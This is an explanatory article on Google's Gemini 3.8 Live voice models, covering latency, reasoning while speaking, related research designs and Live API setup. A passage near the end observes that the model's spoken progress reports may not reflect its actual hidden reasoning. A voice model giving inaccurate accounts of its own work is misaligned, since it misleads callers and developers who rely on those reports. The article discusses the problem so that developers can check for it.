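# Google's Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking voice models

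## What Google released and how real-time voice models work

Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking are artificial intelligence models that hold spoken conversations in real time. Google released both on 15 September 2026. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) calls them the company's "most advanced live dialogue models yet". *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that they work in 97 languages and can change language mid-conversation. The models also accept text and pictures, including still frames from a video camera, so a user can hold up a broken appliance and ask about it.

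The two models differ mainly in how much they reason. Gemini 3.8 Live is cheaper and simpler. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, recommends it on the product page *Live dialogue* for "efficient high-volume deployments", which would include a shop's telephone agent that takes thousands of routine calls. Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (from here on, Extended Thinking) is for problems with several steps. It keeps reasoning in the background while it speaks, and it tells the user how the work is going.

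Developers could build with both models from the first day through the Gemini API (Google's programming interface to its models) and Google AI Studio, a website for trying them out. Google labeled both models "generally available", meaning ready for production use. Enterprise customers had a private preview. Li (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*, reported that Extended Thinking also powered the voice features available to ordinary users in the Gemini app, Gmail and Google's note-taking app, Keep.

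Gemini Live, the Live API and Gemini 3.8 Live are different things with similar names. Gemini Live is the voice mode of the Gemini app, which consumers use on their phones. The Live API is an interface for programmers, a two-way connection over which an application streams audio to a Gemini model and gets audio back. Gemini 3.8 Live is one of the models available through that interface. By Li's account, Gemini Live runs on Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking rather than Gemini 3.8 Live, and before September it ran on an older model. The Live API has outlasted several models. When Google Cloud, the company's division for business customers, announced the interface's general availability in *Gemini Live API Now GA on Vertex AI*, the model behind it was Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio. The interface also provides access to models that don't hold conversations, such as one that only transcribes.

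### From Gemini 3.1 Flash Live to Gemini 4 Live

The September release came during a busy year for Google's speech products. Most of the dates below come from Google's Gemini API changelog.

| Date in 2026 | Release | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (preview) | Holds spoken conversations; the direct predecessor |
| June | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate (preview) | Translates speech into speech |
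| August | Upgrade of Gemini Live | Improves the voice mode of the Gemini app |
| 26 August | Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Turns speech into text, from recordings or live |
| 15 September | Gemini 3.8 Live and Extended Thinking | Hold spoken conversations |
| 22–23 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS | Turn text into speech |
| 2 December | Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate | Converse and translate; the successors |

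Two of these dates are slightly uncertain. A copy of Google's documentation from 26 June at Tech Dev Notes (2026) already included the translation model, so it was released by that day. Google's changelog lists the text-to-speech models under 22 September, but Rechis and Cowen (2026) announced them on 23 September in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*.

The 3.8 models were Google's newest conversational models for eleven weeks, until Google launched Gemini 4 Live on 2 December. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) describes the new model as bringing faster audio. According to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026), it produces its first sound in 0.39 seconds, which Google says is over three times faster than Gemini 3.8 Live. This implies that Gemini 3.8 Live takes at least about 1.2 seconds on the same measure. Gemini 4 Live started rolling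 out on launch day to the Gemini app, Google Search's voice mode, Samsung's smart glasses and developers.

Developers can set how much Gemini 4 Live reasons. In the 3.8 generation, only Extended Thinking has such a setting. Google may therefore be combining the two roles in one model again, but that is a guess. Google compares the new model's speed with Gemini 3.8 Live's, and McNeal reports no successor with the Extended Thinking name.

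Gemini 4 Live is worth considering first for a new project in December 2026. For people who have already built on the 3.8 models, the concern is how long Google will keep serving them. Google can retire models quickly. It released the text model Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August, and by 8 October it had deprecated the model and was sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### How a spoken exchange works

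Suppose a caller asks a shop's voice agent when a parcel will arrive. The microphone turns the sound into numbers, which the shop's software sends to Google in small chunks while the caller is still speaking. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* gives the native format for incoming sound as 16,000 measurements a second at 16 bits each, or 32 kilobytes per second. The connection stays open in both directions for the whole conversation, unlike an ordinary web request, where the software sends one message and waits for one reply.

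A language model processes sound as tokens, the small units that make up its input. A text token is a word or a piece of a word, while an audio token represents a short slice of sound and can carry the pitch and pace of the voice along with the words. The caller's tokens join those of the conversation so far, and the model bases its reply on the whole sequence. Both 3.8 models take up to about 128,000 tokens of input and produce up to about 64,000. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* lists the predecessor's limits as 131,072 and 65,536, which are the same limits written out in full, so the new models did not gain a longer memory.

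The system then has to decide when the caller has finished. It does this with voice activity detection, which means working out from the sound when a person starts and stops speaking. This is hard because a pause in the middle of a sentence sounds much like a pause at the end of one. A caller who says "my order number is" and goes off to find the receipt has not finished their turn (one uninterrupted contribution by either side). A system that waits too briefly will talk over such callers, but a longer wait delays every reply. Google runs the detection automatically by default and lets developers adjust its sensitivity to the start and end of speech.

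A voice model also has to determine whether to respond at all, since it may pick up speech from a television or from a caller who turns aside to talk to a child. Google DeepMind says its live models can distinguish speech directed at them from background chatter, and the Live API has an option that lets a model stay silent when what it picks up is not relevant.

Once the caller's turn is over, the model generates its reply one token at a time, each depending on those before it. The system converts the tokens into audio at 24,000 samples a second, and Google's server sends it back in chunks. The shop's software plays the first chunk while the model is still producing later ones, so the caller starts hearing the reply before it is complete.

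What the caller does notice is latency, the time from the end of their speech to the first sound of the reply. Several things go into it:

- the pause that the system needs before it treats the turn as over
- the trip across the network and back
- any reasoning that the model does before it speaks
- the generation of the first chunk of sound

The rest of the reply does not count, as long as the model produces sound faster than the caller listens to it.

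Callers also interrupt replies, which Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* calls "barge-in", a term from the telephone industry. When the system detects the caller's voice during a reply, Google's server cancels the rest of the generation and notifies the shop's software, which has to stop playback and discard any queued audio. The session's history keeps only what the server had already sent.

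That last rule can cause a problem because the caller may not have heard all the audio the server has sent. Suppose the server has sent ten seconds of a reply when the caller interrupts, having heard only three. According to Google's description, the history can then contain seven seconds of speech the caller never heard, and the model may continue as if the caller had heard it all.

### Cascades and native audio models

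The exchange above assumes a native audio model, a single model that takes in sound and produces speech directly. Google also calls this "audio-to-audio." The older design, called a cascade, chains together three systems. The first transcribes the caller's question, a text model then writes an answer, and the third reads the answer aloud.

A cascade tends to be slower because each system needs output from the one before it. The stages can partly overlap, since the speech system can start on the first sentence while the text model writes the next, but the waits for each stage's first output still add up. In *Feature request*, a post on the forum of LiveKit, which makes tools for building voice agents, a developer reported delays for the text model Gemini 3.5 Flash at its lowest reasoning setting. The median time to the first token was about 0.88 seconds, and in the slowest tenth of cases it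 was 0.98 seconds or more. Those figures cover only the middle stage of a cascade. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Google's native audio model from March, took 0.96 seconds for the whole process at its own lowest setting. The comparison is rough, because the models and set-ups differ and the forum post is not a controlled test. Native models can also be slow, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took about three seconds when it reasoned at length.

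The second drawback of a cascade is that it loses the caller's tone. If the agent says that the parcel is late for the third time and the caller answers "great", the transcript looks like satisfaction. A text model that receives only the transcript cannot recover the sarcasm, and the speech system at the end of the chain has to infer the reply's tone from text. Transcription errors also carry through, so if the first system writes "fifty" for "fifteen", the text model works with fifty. A native model processes the audio directly. Fortin and Schaeff (2026), in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, wrote that the March model was better at recognising pitch and pace than Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, and the Live API has an option that adapts the model's manner to the user's expression and tone. Both are the vendor's descriptions of its own product, and a model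 with access to a caller's tone may still misread it.

Cascades are much easier to inspect, however. Each exchange produces a transcript of the question and a written answer, and the answer exists before anyone hears it. A bank could check every sentence for forbidden promises and block any that contain them. When something goes wrong, its engineers can see whether the transcription or the text model failed, and they can replace one system without changing the other two.

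A native audio model is harder to check. Developers can switch on transcripts of both sides of the conversation in the Live API, and these are useful as records. But the model works from the sound, so developers cannot tell for certain from the accuracy of the caller's transcript whether the model understood the caller. Filtering the output is also harder because the sound is already on its way to the caller. The shop's software would have to hold the audio back until the check was done, which would lose some of the speed that was the reason for choosing a native model.

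Google sells models for both designs. *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026) introduced developers to both the new conversational models and the transcription model. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS, a text-to-speech model it described as suited to "real-time voice agent cascades". Google evidently expects continued demand for cascades, and a business that must check each sentence before a customer hears it has good reason to use one.

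### Reasoning takes time, and silence sounds like failure

Many current models do better on hard questions if they reason first, generating tokens that work through the problem before those that make up the answer. This takes time. The delay is tolerable in a typed chat because the user can see that something is happening, but a caller on the telephone can't. People usually answer one another within a fraction of a second, so after three seconds of silence a caller may well wonder if the line has gone dead. They may say "hello?", which the system can treat as an interruption and discard the reply it was preparing. Fortin and Schaeff wrote in March that every millisecond of latency "strips away the natural flow of the conversation".

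Gemini 3.1 Flash Live responded faster when it reasoned less, but its answers were much less accurate. Developers could set how much it reasoned by choosing one of four thinking levels (minimal, low, medium or high). The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reports results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which ran the model on Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning on spoken questions. At the high level, the model scored 95.9% and took 2.98 seconds to respond. Only Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime scored higher, with 97.0%. At the minimal level, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 70.5% and took 0.96 seconds.

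Responding two seconds faster raised the share of wrong answers from about 4% to nearly 30%. The Decoder reported only the highest and lowest settings, so the low or medium setting may have kept most of the accuracy with an acceptable delay. But Google made minimal the default to get the lowest latency, so developers who didn't change the setting got the version with the nearly 30% error rate.

Function calls caused silence as well as reasoning. To look up a parcel, a shop's voice agent makes a function call, which is a request for the shop's own software to run an operation and return the result. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live stopped the conversation during each function call and did not begin its reply until the result came back. If the shop's database took four seconds, the caller waited those four seconds in silence, whatever the thinking level.

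The September release is aimed at both problems. Wheatley described the launch as an attempt to deal with the latency of voice agents. Both 3.8 models can keep talking during a function call. Gemini 3.8 Live mixes its reasoning in with its reply and has no adjustable thinking level. Google recommends it as the default for most voice agents that need to respond quickly. Extended Thinking keeps the low, medium and high thinking levels but drops minimal. It reasons in the background, which Google DeepMind says it does "without stalling the conversation". It still needs time to work out a hard answer, but the caller hears speech in the meantime, which can be as simple as "let me check that".

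Latency is measured to the first sound of the reply, and with Extended Thinking that sound may be "let me check that" rather than the start of an answer. The predecessor reasoned before it spoke, so its first sound usually came close to the start of the answer. With Extended Thinking there can be a long gap between the two, so a developer who wants to know how long callers wait to hear their parcel's delivery date has to time that separately. The 0.39 seconds that Google reports for Gemini 4 Live is also a time to first audio.

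## How Extended Thinking reasons while it speaks

Google describes a different way of combining reasoning with speech for each of the two September models. Gemini 3.8 Live uses what Google calls "interleaved reasoning". The term suggests that the model alternates between reasoning and speaking, though Google doesn't say how long each stretch lasts. Developers moving to this model from the March one must remove the thinking level from the session's settings.

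Extended Thinking's background reasoning can continue after the turn in which it began. Google's *Gemini Live API Development Skill* (2026), a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, describes the feature as "multi-step background reasoning with spoken conversational fillers". A filler is a short phrase, such as "let me check that", that acknowledges a request without answering it. According to Wheatley, both September models use such phrases. Google DeepMind mentions spoken progress reports only for Extended Thinking.

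On the March model, a higher thinking level meant a longer silence before the reply. With Extended Thinking, most of the extra time should fall between the filler and the answer, but Google's guide doesn't give token counts or times for the three levels. According to *Gemini Live API*, LiveKit's guide to using Google's voice models with its tools, LiveKit's hosted service defaults to the low level, so a disappointing first trial there may have tested only the lowest setting.

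### One request, second by second

Suppose a caller asks a shop's voice agent which of three washing machines would cost the least over five years, at four washes a week. The agent has to look up three prices and three energy ratings, work out the running costs and compare the totals. The wording and timings below are invented, but the last column follows Google's rules for the status signal.

| Seconds after the question | What the caller hears or says | What happens in the background | Status |
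|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Model: "Let me check that." | Reasoning starts | In progress |
| 2.5 | Silence | The shop's software looks up prices and energy ratings | In progress |
| 6 | Model: "I have the prices. I'm working out the running costs now." | Reasoning continues | In progress |
| 10 | Caller: "It has to fit under an 82-centimetre counter." | Reasoning continues | In progress |
| 14 | Model: "Under 82 centimetres, okay." | The shop's software looks up heights, and the model rules out one machine | In progress |
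| 19 | Model gives the answer | Reasoning is over | In progress |
| 27 | Silence | Nothing | Idle |

The caller hears a sound after 1.5 seconds but waits 19 seconds for an answer. Part of the longer wait is due to the caller adding a condition that changed the task.

In this example the caller adds the condition during a pause. If they had spoken over the progress report at second 7, the system would have treated it as an interruption. An interruption stops the speech, and Google's server also discards any pending function calls and sends the shop's software a list of the cancelled ones. If the energy ratings had not come back by then, the model would have to request them again.

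Google's capabilities guide doesn't explain how an interruption affects reasoning already under way. *Gemini Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to Google's documentation, records a September warning that messages sent on a blind timer can interrupt reasoning in a robotics model that also runs on the Live API. Extended Thinking may behave differently. A developer can test this by speaking over a progress report in one call, saying the same words during a pause in another, and comparing how long the answers take.

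### A finished turn is not a finished job

In the example, the model's first turn ends at about 2.5 seconds, after it says "Let me check that," when the job has barely begun. With older voice models, software could usually assume that the model had nothing left to do when its turn ended. That assumption fails with Extended Thinking, so Google provides a separate signal, the interaction status, which is IN_PROGRESS while work continues and IDLE when the session has nothing under way.

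Several things that used to end at nearly the same moment can now end many seconds apart:

- The server finishes generating a stretch of speech.
- The model's turn ends, and the server sends a message marking it complete.
- The caller's device finishes playing the audio, which only the application can detect.
- The whole job ends, and the interaction status changes to IDLE.

*Gemini.Types.Live.ServerContent*, documentation for the third-party programming library GeminiEx, shows that the Live API already had separate messages for the first two of these. The interaction status adds the last.

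A developer could easily make this mistake by adapting Google's own sample code. Several JavaScript examples in the capabilities guide, written for Gemini 3.8 Live, collect messages until the model's turn is complete and then close the session. This works for a short exchange with that model. With Extended Thinking, the same code could record "Let me check that" as the entire reply and close the session.

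Other software has the same weakness. Many telephone systems ask "Are you still there?" or end the call after a period of quiet, and a timer that starts at the end of each turn would go off while the model is still reasoning. An automated test that grades the first completed turn would grade the filler. Waiting for IDLE before starting the timer or the grading fixes both problems, but IDLE only means that work has stopped, whether or not the answer is correct.

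Gemini 3.8 Live can also finish a sentence while a function call is still running, but that call runs in the shop's own software, which can track it. Extended Thinking's reasoning runs on Google's servers, where the application can't observe it directly. Without the status signal, a developer couldn't reliably tell whether the model was still thinking or had finished.

### Where the time for reasoning comes from

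Google has not published how Extended Thinking works internally. Its documentation describes the settings and messages developers see, and DeepMind's page describes the behavior users hear. Neither explains whether one model both reasons and talks or two models divide the work. Google also does not describe how the system chooses when to report progress, or whether new speech from the caller reaches the reasoning word by word or only at the end of a turn.

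Some of the designs researchers have published for the same problem rely on the fact that a model can generate speech much faster than anyone can listen to it. The Live API's server also generates content as quickly as it can, according to GeminiEx, and the application may store the content and play it at normal speed.

Suppose one second of audio takes 12.5 speech tokens and the server generates 80 tokens a second. Two seconds of speech then need 25 speech tokens plus about 13 text tokens for the words, or about 38 in total. The server generates these in just under half a second. The caller takes two seconds to hear them, so the server has about a second and a half left, enough to generate about 120 tokens of hidden reasoning.

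More generally, if a chunk of speech lasts *D* seconds and takes *n* tokens, and the server generates *g* tokens a second, then

room for reasoning = *gD* − *n* tokens per chunk.

With the numbers above, that is 80 × 2 − 38 = 122 tokens. If the model generates more reasoning tokens than this between chunks, the audio runs out and the caller hears a gap. A busy or slow server has a smaller *g*, and at 19 tokens a second no tokens would be left for reasoning.

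### Alternating reasoning with speech

*STITCH* (2025) uses this spare time for reasoning. The model generates a fixed number of reasoning tokens, then a fixed number of text tokens, then a fixed number of speech tokens, and repeats the cycle. The caller hears only the speech. While each chunk of speech plays, the model generates the next part of a single continuous chain of thought. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples arranged in this pattern, training it as usual to predict the next token.

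STITCH has two versions. STITCH-R reasons first, so the caller hears nothing until it finishes one piece of reasoning. STITCH-S speaks first, which removes that wait, but it produces its opening words without any hidden reasoning. The STITCH paper reports that the method could match the latency of models with no hidden reasoning while beating them by 15% on sets of mathematics problems. On questions that did not require reasoning, it did about as well as those models.

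A single model takes longer to reach the answer if it talks while it thinks. The table uses the same round numbers for a question that needs 600 tokens of reasoning, with 120 tokens of reasoning in each cycle. It leaves out network delays and the time needed to detect the end of the caller's turn.

| Design | First sound | First words with all the reasoning behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Reason fully, then speak | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
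| STITCH-R | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| STITCH-S | 0.5 seconds | 10.5 seconds |

These figures are calculations, not results from the paper. The alternating designs reach the fully reasoned words about two seconds later because the model uses part of its capacity for speech and the caller has to hear each chunk before the next one can play. But the caller avoids six seconds or more of silence at the start. On the telephone, that is probably worth the later answer if the model can say something useful in the meantime.

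### Separate reasoning and reasoning while listening

*Mind-Paced Speaking* (2025) describes a system with two models, a "Formulation Brain" that reasons and an "Articulation Brain" that turns the reasoning so far into fluent speech. The researchers argue that alternating designs damage the chain of thought by constantly switching between thinking and speaking. When set to start speaking without waiting for any reasoning, their system scored 92.8% on Spoken-MQA, a test of spoken mathematics questions, and 82.5 on URO-Bench, a test of spoken conversation. They reported that it reasoned comparably to models that finish thinking before they speak.

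Using separate models also changes the calculations in the table. If the reasoning model doesn't have to generate speech, it can produce the 600 tokens in 7.5 seconds, however much the other model says in the meantime. But the operator has to run two models during every call.

Both designs start work when the user stops talking. *SHANKS* (2025) instead divides the user's speech into fixed-length chunks and generates hidden reasoning after each one, while the user is still speaking. The model can then make function calls early or interrupt the user. In one test, users talked through their solutions to math problems, and the model had to interrupt when they made a mistake. Its interruptions were 37.1% more accurate than those of a version that interrupted without reasoning. In another test, the system completed 56.9% of the required function calls before the user finished their turn.

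The shop's software could look up the washing machine prices as soon as the caller named the machines, and have them ready by the time the caller said "four washes a week". But people change their minds mid-sentence, so a system that acts on half a request will sometimes do the wrong thing. Such a mistake is much more serious for an order or a refund than for a price lookup.

The three papers used different tests, so their scores can't be compared to find the best design. The papers do show that a voice model can improve its answers with hidden reasoning without making the user wait in silence for all of it. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a test can check the final answer automatically. Answers in a customer service call are harder to check this way, and a caller may care as much about what the model says before the answer as about the answer itself.

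### What the caller hears in the meantime

A filler such as "let me check that" can delay the answer, and there is little need for one when a database replies in a tenth of a second. If the model starts a one-second filler just before the answer is ready, it has to either finish the filler first or cut it off. Pydantic, which makes software tools for building AI agents, warns in its instructions for using Gemini with asynchronous function calls (those that run while the conversation continues) that a fast result can interrupt speech that has barely begun and leave an empty turn in the conversation's history. It therefore recommends asynchronous calls for slow operations. The warning is about Google's live models in general and doesn't mention the 3.8 generation, but it is worth testing with Extended Thinking, which has no other kind of function call.

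Fillers also become less reassuring with repetition. A caller who hears "Let me check that" before every reply may find it more irritating than a short pause.

Speaking part of the answer before the reasoning is finished is riskier, because the model can't take back what the caller has heard. In the STITCH-R example, the first two seconds of speech are based on only 120 of the 600 reasoning tokens. If the model opens with "The cheapest is the second one" and the remaining reasoning points to the third, it has to correct itself aloud. By then, some callers will have written down the first answer or hung up.

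How much this matters depends on what the model says before it finishes reasoning. "Let me check that" makes no claim about washing machines, so later reasoning can't contradict it. "I have the prices" is a claim about the work done so far, and is already true or false when the model says it. "The second one looks cheapest so far" is a provisional answer, and callers may forget the "so far". Developers who use Extended Thinking for consequential tasks could instruct it to hold back provisional answers and test whether it does. Google's guide doesn't report how often the model has to correct itself.

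Progress reports may also not match the model's actual reasoning. A model can generate the sentence "I'm comparing the running costs now" because it fits the conversation, even if the hidden reasoning hasn't reached that point. Neither Google's capabilities guide nor DeepMind's page describes a test of how closely the progress reports match the reasoning.

Developers can check some of what the model says it is doing. If it tells a caller that it is looking up the order, the shop's software should have received a function call at about that time. Comparing the function call log with the speech transcript will show any lookups that the model reported but never made. This works only for actions that pass through the shop's software, so it can't verify claims to be comparing, calculating or double-checking, which happen inside the model.

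Developers can switch on thought summaries for Extended Thinking. These outline the hidden reasoning but are not the reasoning itself. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers a different programming interface, says that developers using that interface always receive an encrypted record of the model's reasoning state and can also request a readable summary. A developer can therefore compare the spoken progress report with the summary, but can't check either one against the original reasoning. A mismatch is worth investigating, but agreement proves less because the summary may leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong.

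The summaries can also be missing from a company's records. LiveKit's plugin for Google's models, for example, omits the model's thoughts from its transcripts. Someone investigating a complaint from such a transcript would see the model promise to check something and then answer, but no record of how it reached that answer. To have that record, a company has to turn on the summaries before the call and store them separately.

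## Building a voice agent on the Live API

To start a conversation, the developer's software connects to Google over a WebSocket, a type of two-way web connection. It names a model, either `gemini-3.8-live` or `gemini-3.8-live-extended-thinking`, and sends the settings for the session. For a shop's telephone agent, the settings in Python could look like this:

```python
config = {
    "response_modalities": ["AUDIO"],
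    "system_instruction": "You answer the phone for a furniture shop.",
    "input_audio_transcription": {},
    "output_audio_transcription": {},
    "realtime_input_config": {
        "automatic_activity_detection": {"silence_duration_ms": 800}
    },
    "session_resumption": {},
    "context_window_compression": {"sliding_window": {}},
}
```

The first setting requests spoken replies, the only kind these models give. A developer who also wants text needs transcripts, which the two transcription lines turn on for both the caller and the model. The last three settings control turn-taking and call length. If the agent will look up orders, the software must also describe the lookup function here, because Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* requires developers to declare every function at the start of a session.

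In Google's standard setup, the developer's server holds the connection to the Live API. An app that connects directly from a customer's phone needs a short-lived access token instead of the developer's permanent key.

Google offers the Live API through two services, the Gemini API and Google Cloud's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), and some details differ between them. For example, the reasoning model's name in Google Cloud's documentation is `gemini-3.8-live-extended-thinking-preview`, so code moved between the services may need a new model name.

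### Sending and receiving sound, pictures and text

The software sends the caller's voice as uncompressed 16-bit audio with no file header. Google's *Live API best practices* recommends chunks of 20 to 40 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples a second, that is 640 to 1,280 bytes a chunk and 25 to 50 chunks a second. Larger chunks mean fewer messages, but the software waits longer to fill each chunk before sending it.

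Telephone lines often carry only 8,000 audio samples a second. The Live API can convert other rates to 16,000, as long as the software labels each chunk of audio with its true rate. If the software labels 8,000-sample audio as 16,000, the model receives speech at double speed, and the transcripts will probably be nonsense.

The model always returns audio at 24,000 samples a second. Software that plays it at 16,000 stretches a ten-second reply to fifteen seconds and lowers the pitch. A single server message can hold several parts, such as audio and its transcript, so code that reads only the first part will drop sound or words.

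If the audio stops for more than a second, for example because the caller mutes the microphone, Google advises sending an end-of-stream signal so that the server processes any sound it is still holding. The software can start sending audio again at any time.

The model also waits for input before it speaks. If a shop wants it to answer the phone with a greeting, the developer can send a short text prompt, such as "Greet the caller", as soon as the call connects.

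The software can send text during a call in two ways. Realtime input gets the fastest response, but Google doesn't guarantee the order in which the model receives it relative to other input. Client content enters the conversation in a fixed order, and the shop could use it to give the model the caller's name and recent orders. If the software marks client content as a complete turn, the model stops speaking, so background information should be sent without that mark.

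The Live API accepts video as separate JPEG or PNG frames, at most one per second. That is enough to show the model a broken hinge, but a fault that lasts a fifth of a second could easily fall between two frames. LiveKit's software sends one frame per second while the user is speaking and one every three seconds otherwise. Developers can lower the resolution setting to reduce the number of tokens each frame uses.

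The models choose which language to reply in, and developers can't set it with a language code. If the agent should reply in a particular language other than English, Google recommends a firm written instruction. Wheatley's launch report gave the number of languages as 97, while Google's documentation lists 99, probably because it counts simplified and traditional Chinese separately, as well as Brazilian and European Portuguese. Neither number measures quality, so a shop with Welsh-speaking customers should test the agent in Welsh.

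### Keeping a long call connected

By default, a session can last 15 minutes with audio alone and two minutes with audio and video. But according to Google's *Session management with Live API*, each connection lasts only about ten minutes, and the session ends with it unless the developer has turned on session resumption.

A 25-minute call therefore needs both session resumption, which carries the conversation from one connection to the next, and context window compression, which removes the 15-minute limit. Without resumption, the call would drop after about ten minutes, so even a 12-minute call needs it.

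The software resumes a conversation with a handle, a code that identifies the conversation's saved state. The server sends new handles during the call, and the software keeps the latest one. Before a connection closes, the server sends a GoAway warning with the time left. The software can then use the handle to open a new connection, preferably while nobody is speaking, and hold any audio from the caller during the switch. Google Cloud also has a "transparent" mode that lets the software resend messages the server had not yet processed.

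A handle stays valid for two hours after the session ends. A customer whose phone dies could call back within that time and continue where they left off. The shop should still check who is calling, since someone else in the household may use the same number.

Compression uses a sliding window, which drops the oldest part of the conversation when the history reaches a size the developer can set. On a long call, the model can therefore lose an order number that the caller gave in the first minute. The shop's software should store such details and send them to the model again when they are needed.

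*Manage sessions for the Live API*, from Google's app-building platform Firebase, attributes the time limits to the models' 128,000-token memory and gives rates of 25 tokens a second for audio and 258 for video. At those rates, though, 15 minutes of audio uses only 22,500 tokens, and two minutes of audio and video about 34,000. Replies and text also use tokens, but even if the model's speech used as many as the caller's audio, the 15-minute total would be 45,000. Token counts are therefore not a reliable way to predict when an uncompressed session will end. Firebase also warns that a session with too much history may slow down or produce false statements before it ends.

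### Deciding when the caller has finished

The Live API has three modes of voice activity detection. In automatic mode, Google's server detects both the start and the end of speech. In manual mode, the developer's software does both. In hybrid mode, the server detects the start and the software signals the end. Google added hybrid mode to its guide on 5 August, according to Tech Dev Notes' log, so older tutorials may not mention it.

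The most important automatic setting is the length of silence that ends a turn. A caller might say "My order number is", pause for 600 milliseconds to find the receipt, and then say "four one seven two".

| Silence setting | What happens during the pause | Wait after "two" before the turn ends |
|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | The turn ends, and the model starts work on "My order number is" | 200 milliseconds |
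| 800 milliseconds | The turn stays open, and the model gets the whole sentence | 800 milliseconds |
| 2,000 milliseconds | The turn stays open, and the model gets the whole sentence | 2,000 milliseconds |

With the 200-millisecond setting, the caller starts speaking again 400 milliseconds after the server closed the turn. If the model has already started a reply, the server should treat the new speech as an interruption and cancel the reply. The digits then arrive as a separate turn. Google warns that splitting speech like this lowers the quality of transcripts and replies, because the model loses the context that connects the pieces.

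The 2,000-millisecond setting keeps the sentence whole but adds 1.2 seconds to every reply compared with the 800-millisecond setting. Google recommends 500 to 800 milliseconds and says the server's default is about 800. A setting of 500 would also split this caller's sentence, so an agent that takes order numbers should start near the top of the range. Developers should be careful copying Google's sample code for these settings, because it uses 100 milliseconds and the same guide calls 100 to 200 milliseconds too low.

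Another setting, prefix padding, controls how much audio the server includes from before the detected start of speech. Speech often begins slightly before the detector reacts, so without padding the model may miss the first syllable and receive, for example, "teen" instead of "fifteen".

Hybrid mode is useful because the right pause depends on the question. A silence of 500 milliseconds is usually enough after "Would you like anything else?", but the caller may need two seconds after "What's your order number?" The developer's software can adjust how long it waits before signalling the end of the turn, based on the question the agent has just asked. The server's timer keeps running as a backup, but if it stays at 800 milliseconds, it will cut off any longer pause. The developer therefore has to raise it to at least the longest pause the software should allow.

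Manual mode suits apps where the user holds down a button to talk, because the button marks the start and end of speech. It also suits developers who want to use a better detector. For example, LiveKit has its own end-of-turn detection model, which works directly on audio, and developers must turn off Google's automatic detection to use it.

In manual mode, Google's server no longer adds sound from before the start signal or waits through pauses, so the developer's software has to do both. Google recommends waiting for at least 500 milliseconds of silence. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer with a voice app in production reported that the server sometimes closed the connection with error 1007 if the app sent any audio between the end of one turn and the start signal for the next. The developer solved this by leaving the microphone on but blocking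 the audio during that gap. An app can keep the last fraction of a second of blocked sound and send it after the next start signal, so that the first syllable isn't lost.

### Handling an interruption

When the caller interrupts, the server stops the reply, discards any speech it has not yet sent and cancels pending function calls. The developer's software still has to stop playing the audio it has already received, or the agent will keep talking for several seconds.

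The server can also detect an interruption when the caller hasn't spoken. On a speakerphone, the microphone picks up the agent's own voice, and the server may mistake it for the caller's. The agent then keeps cutting itself off, often just after it starts to speak. The developer in the Google forum thread wrote that echo cancellation, which removes the agent's voice from the microphone signal, mattered more than one would expect. Repeating the same conversation with headphones is a quick test. If the agent stops interrupting itself, the likely cause is echo.

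Cancelling a function call doesn't undo its effects. Suppose the agent requests a refund, the shop's system pays it, and the caller then interrupts the agent's reply with "Wait, one more thing". The server discards the call, so the model never receives the result and may request the refund again. The shop's software needs to check whether it has already refunded that item and, if so, return the first result instead of paying twice. It should identify the refund by order and item, because the second request will have a different function call ID.

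### Looking up an order while the conversation continues

When a caller asks a shop's voice agent, "Where's order 4172?", the model sends a function call with the order number. If the shop's database takes four seconds to return the result, what the caller hears meanwhile depends on whether the function is blocking or non-blocking.

Functions are non-blocking by default in Gemini 3.8 Live, so the model can continue the conversation while it waits for a result. For example, it might say "I'm looking that up" and answer a question about opening hours. With a blocking function, it says nothing more until the result arrives. The developer chooses the mode for each function when declaring it.

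Even when a function is non-blocking, the developer's own code can leave the caller in silence. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* warns that the whole connection freezes if the code waits for a slow database inside the loop that receives messages. The software should run slow lookups as background tasks.

When the lookup finishes, the software sends back the result and can specify when the model should speak about it. For example, the result might arrive when the caller has just asked "What time do you close?" and the model hasn't answered yet.

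| Scheduling option | What the caller hears |
|---|---|
| SILENT | "We close at six." The model saves the delivery date in case the caller asks about the order again. |
| WHEN_IDLE | "We close at six." Then: "Your order will arrive on Thursday." |
| INTERRUPT | "Your order will arrive on Thursday." The model doesn't answer the question about closing time. |

WHEN_IDLE is the default and suits an order lookup. SILENT is better for information the agent may need later, such as the customer's past orders. Google Cloud recommends INTERRUPT only for critical alerts, since it can make the caller lose an answer, as in the last row.

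Google's documents differ on two details of this feature. The third option is INTERRUPTED in the capabilities guide but INTERRUPT in Google Cloud's guide and Google's code samples. The April version of Google's *Tool use with Live API* puts the option inside the function's result, while Google Cloud's more recent guide puts it beside the result. If the server doesn't recognise the option, it may treat it as ordinary data and use the default. A developer can check for this by sending a result marked SILENT and listening for whether the model announces it.

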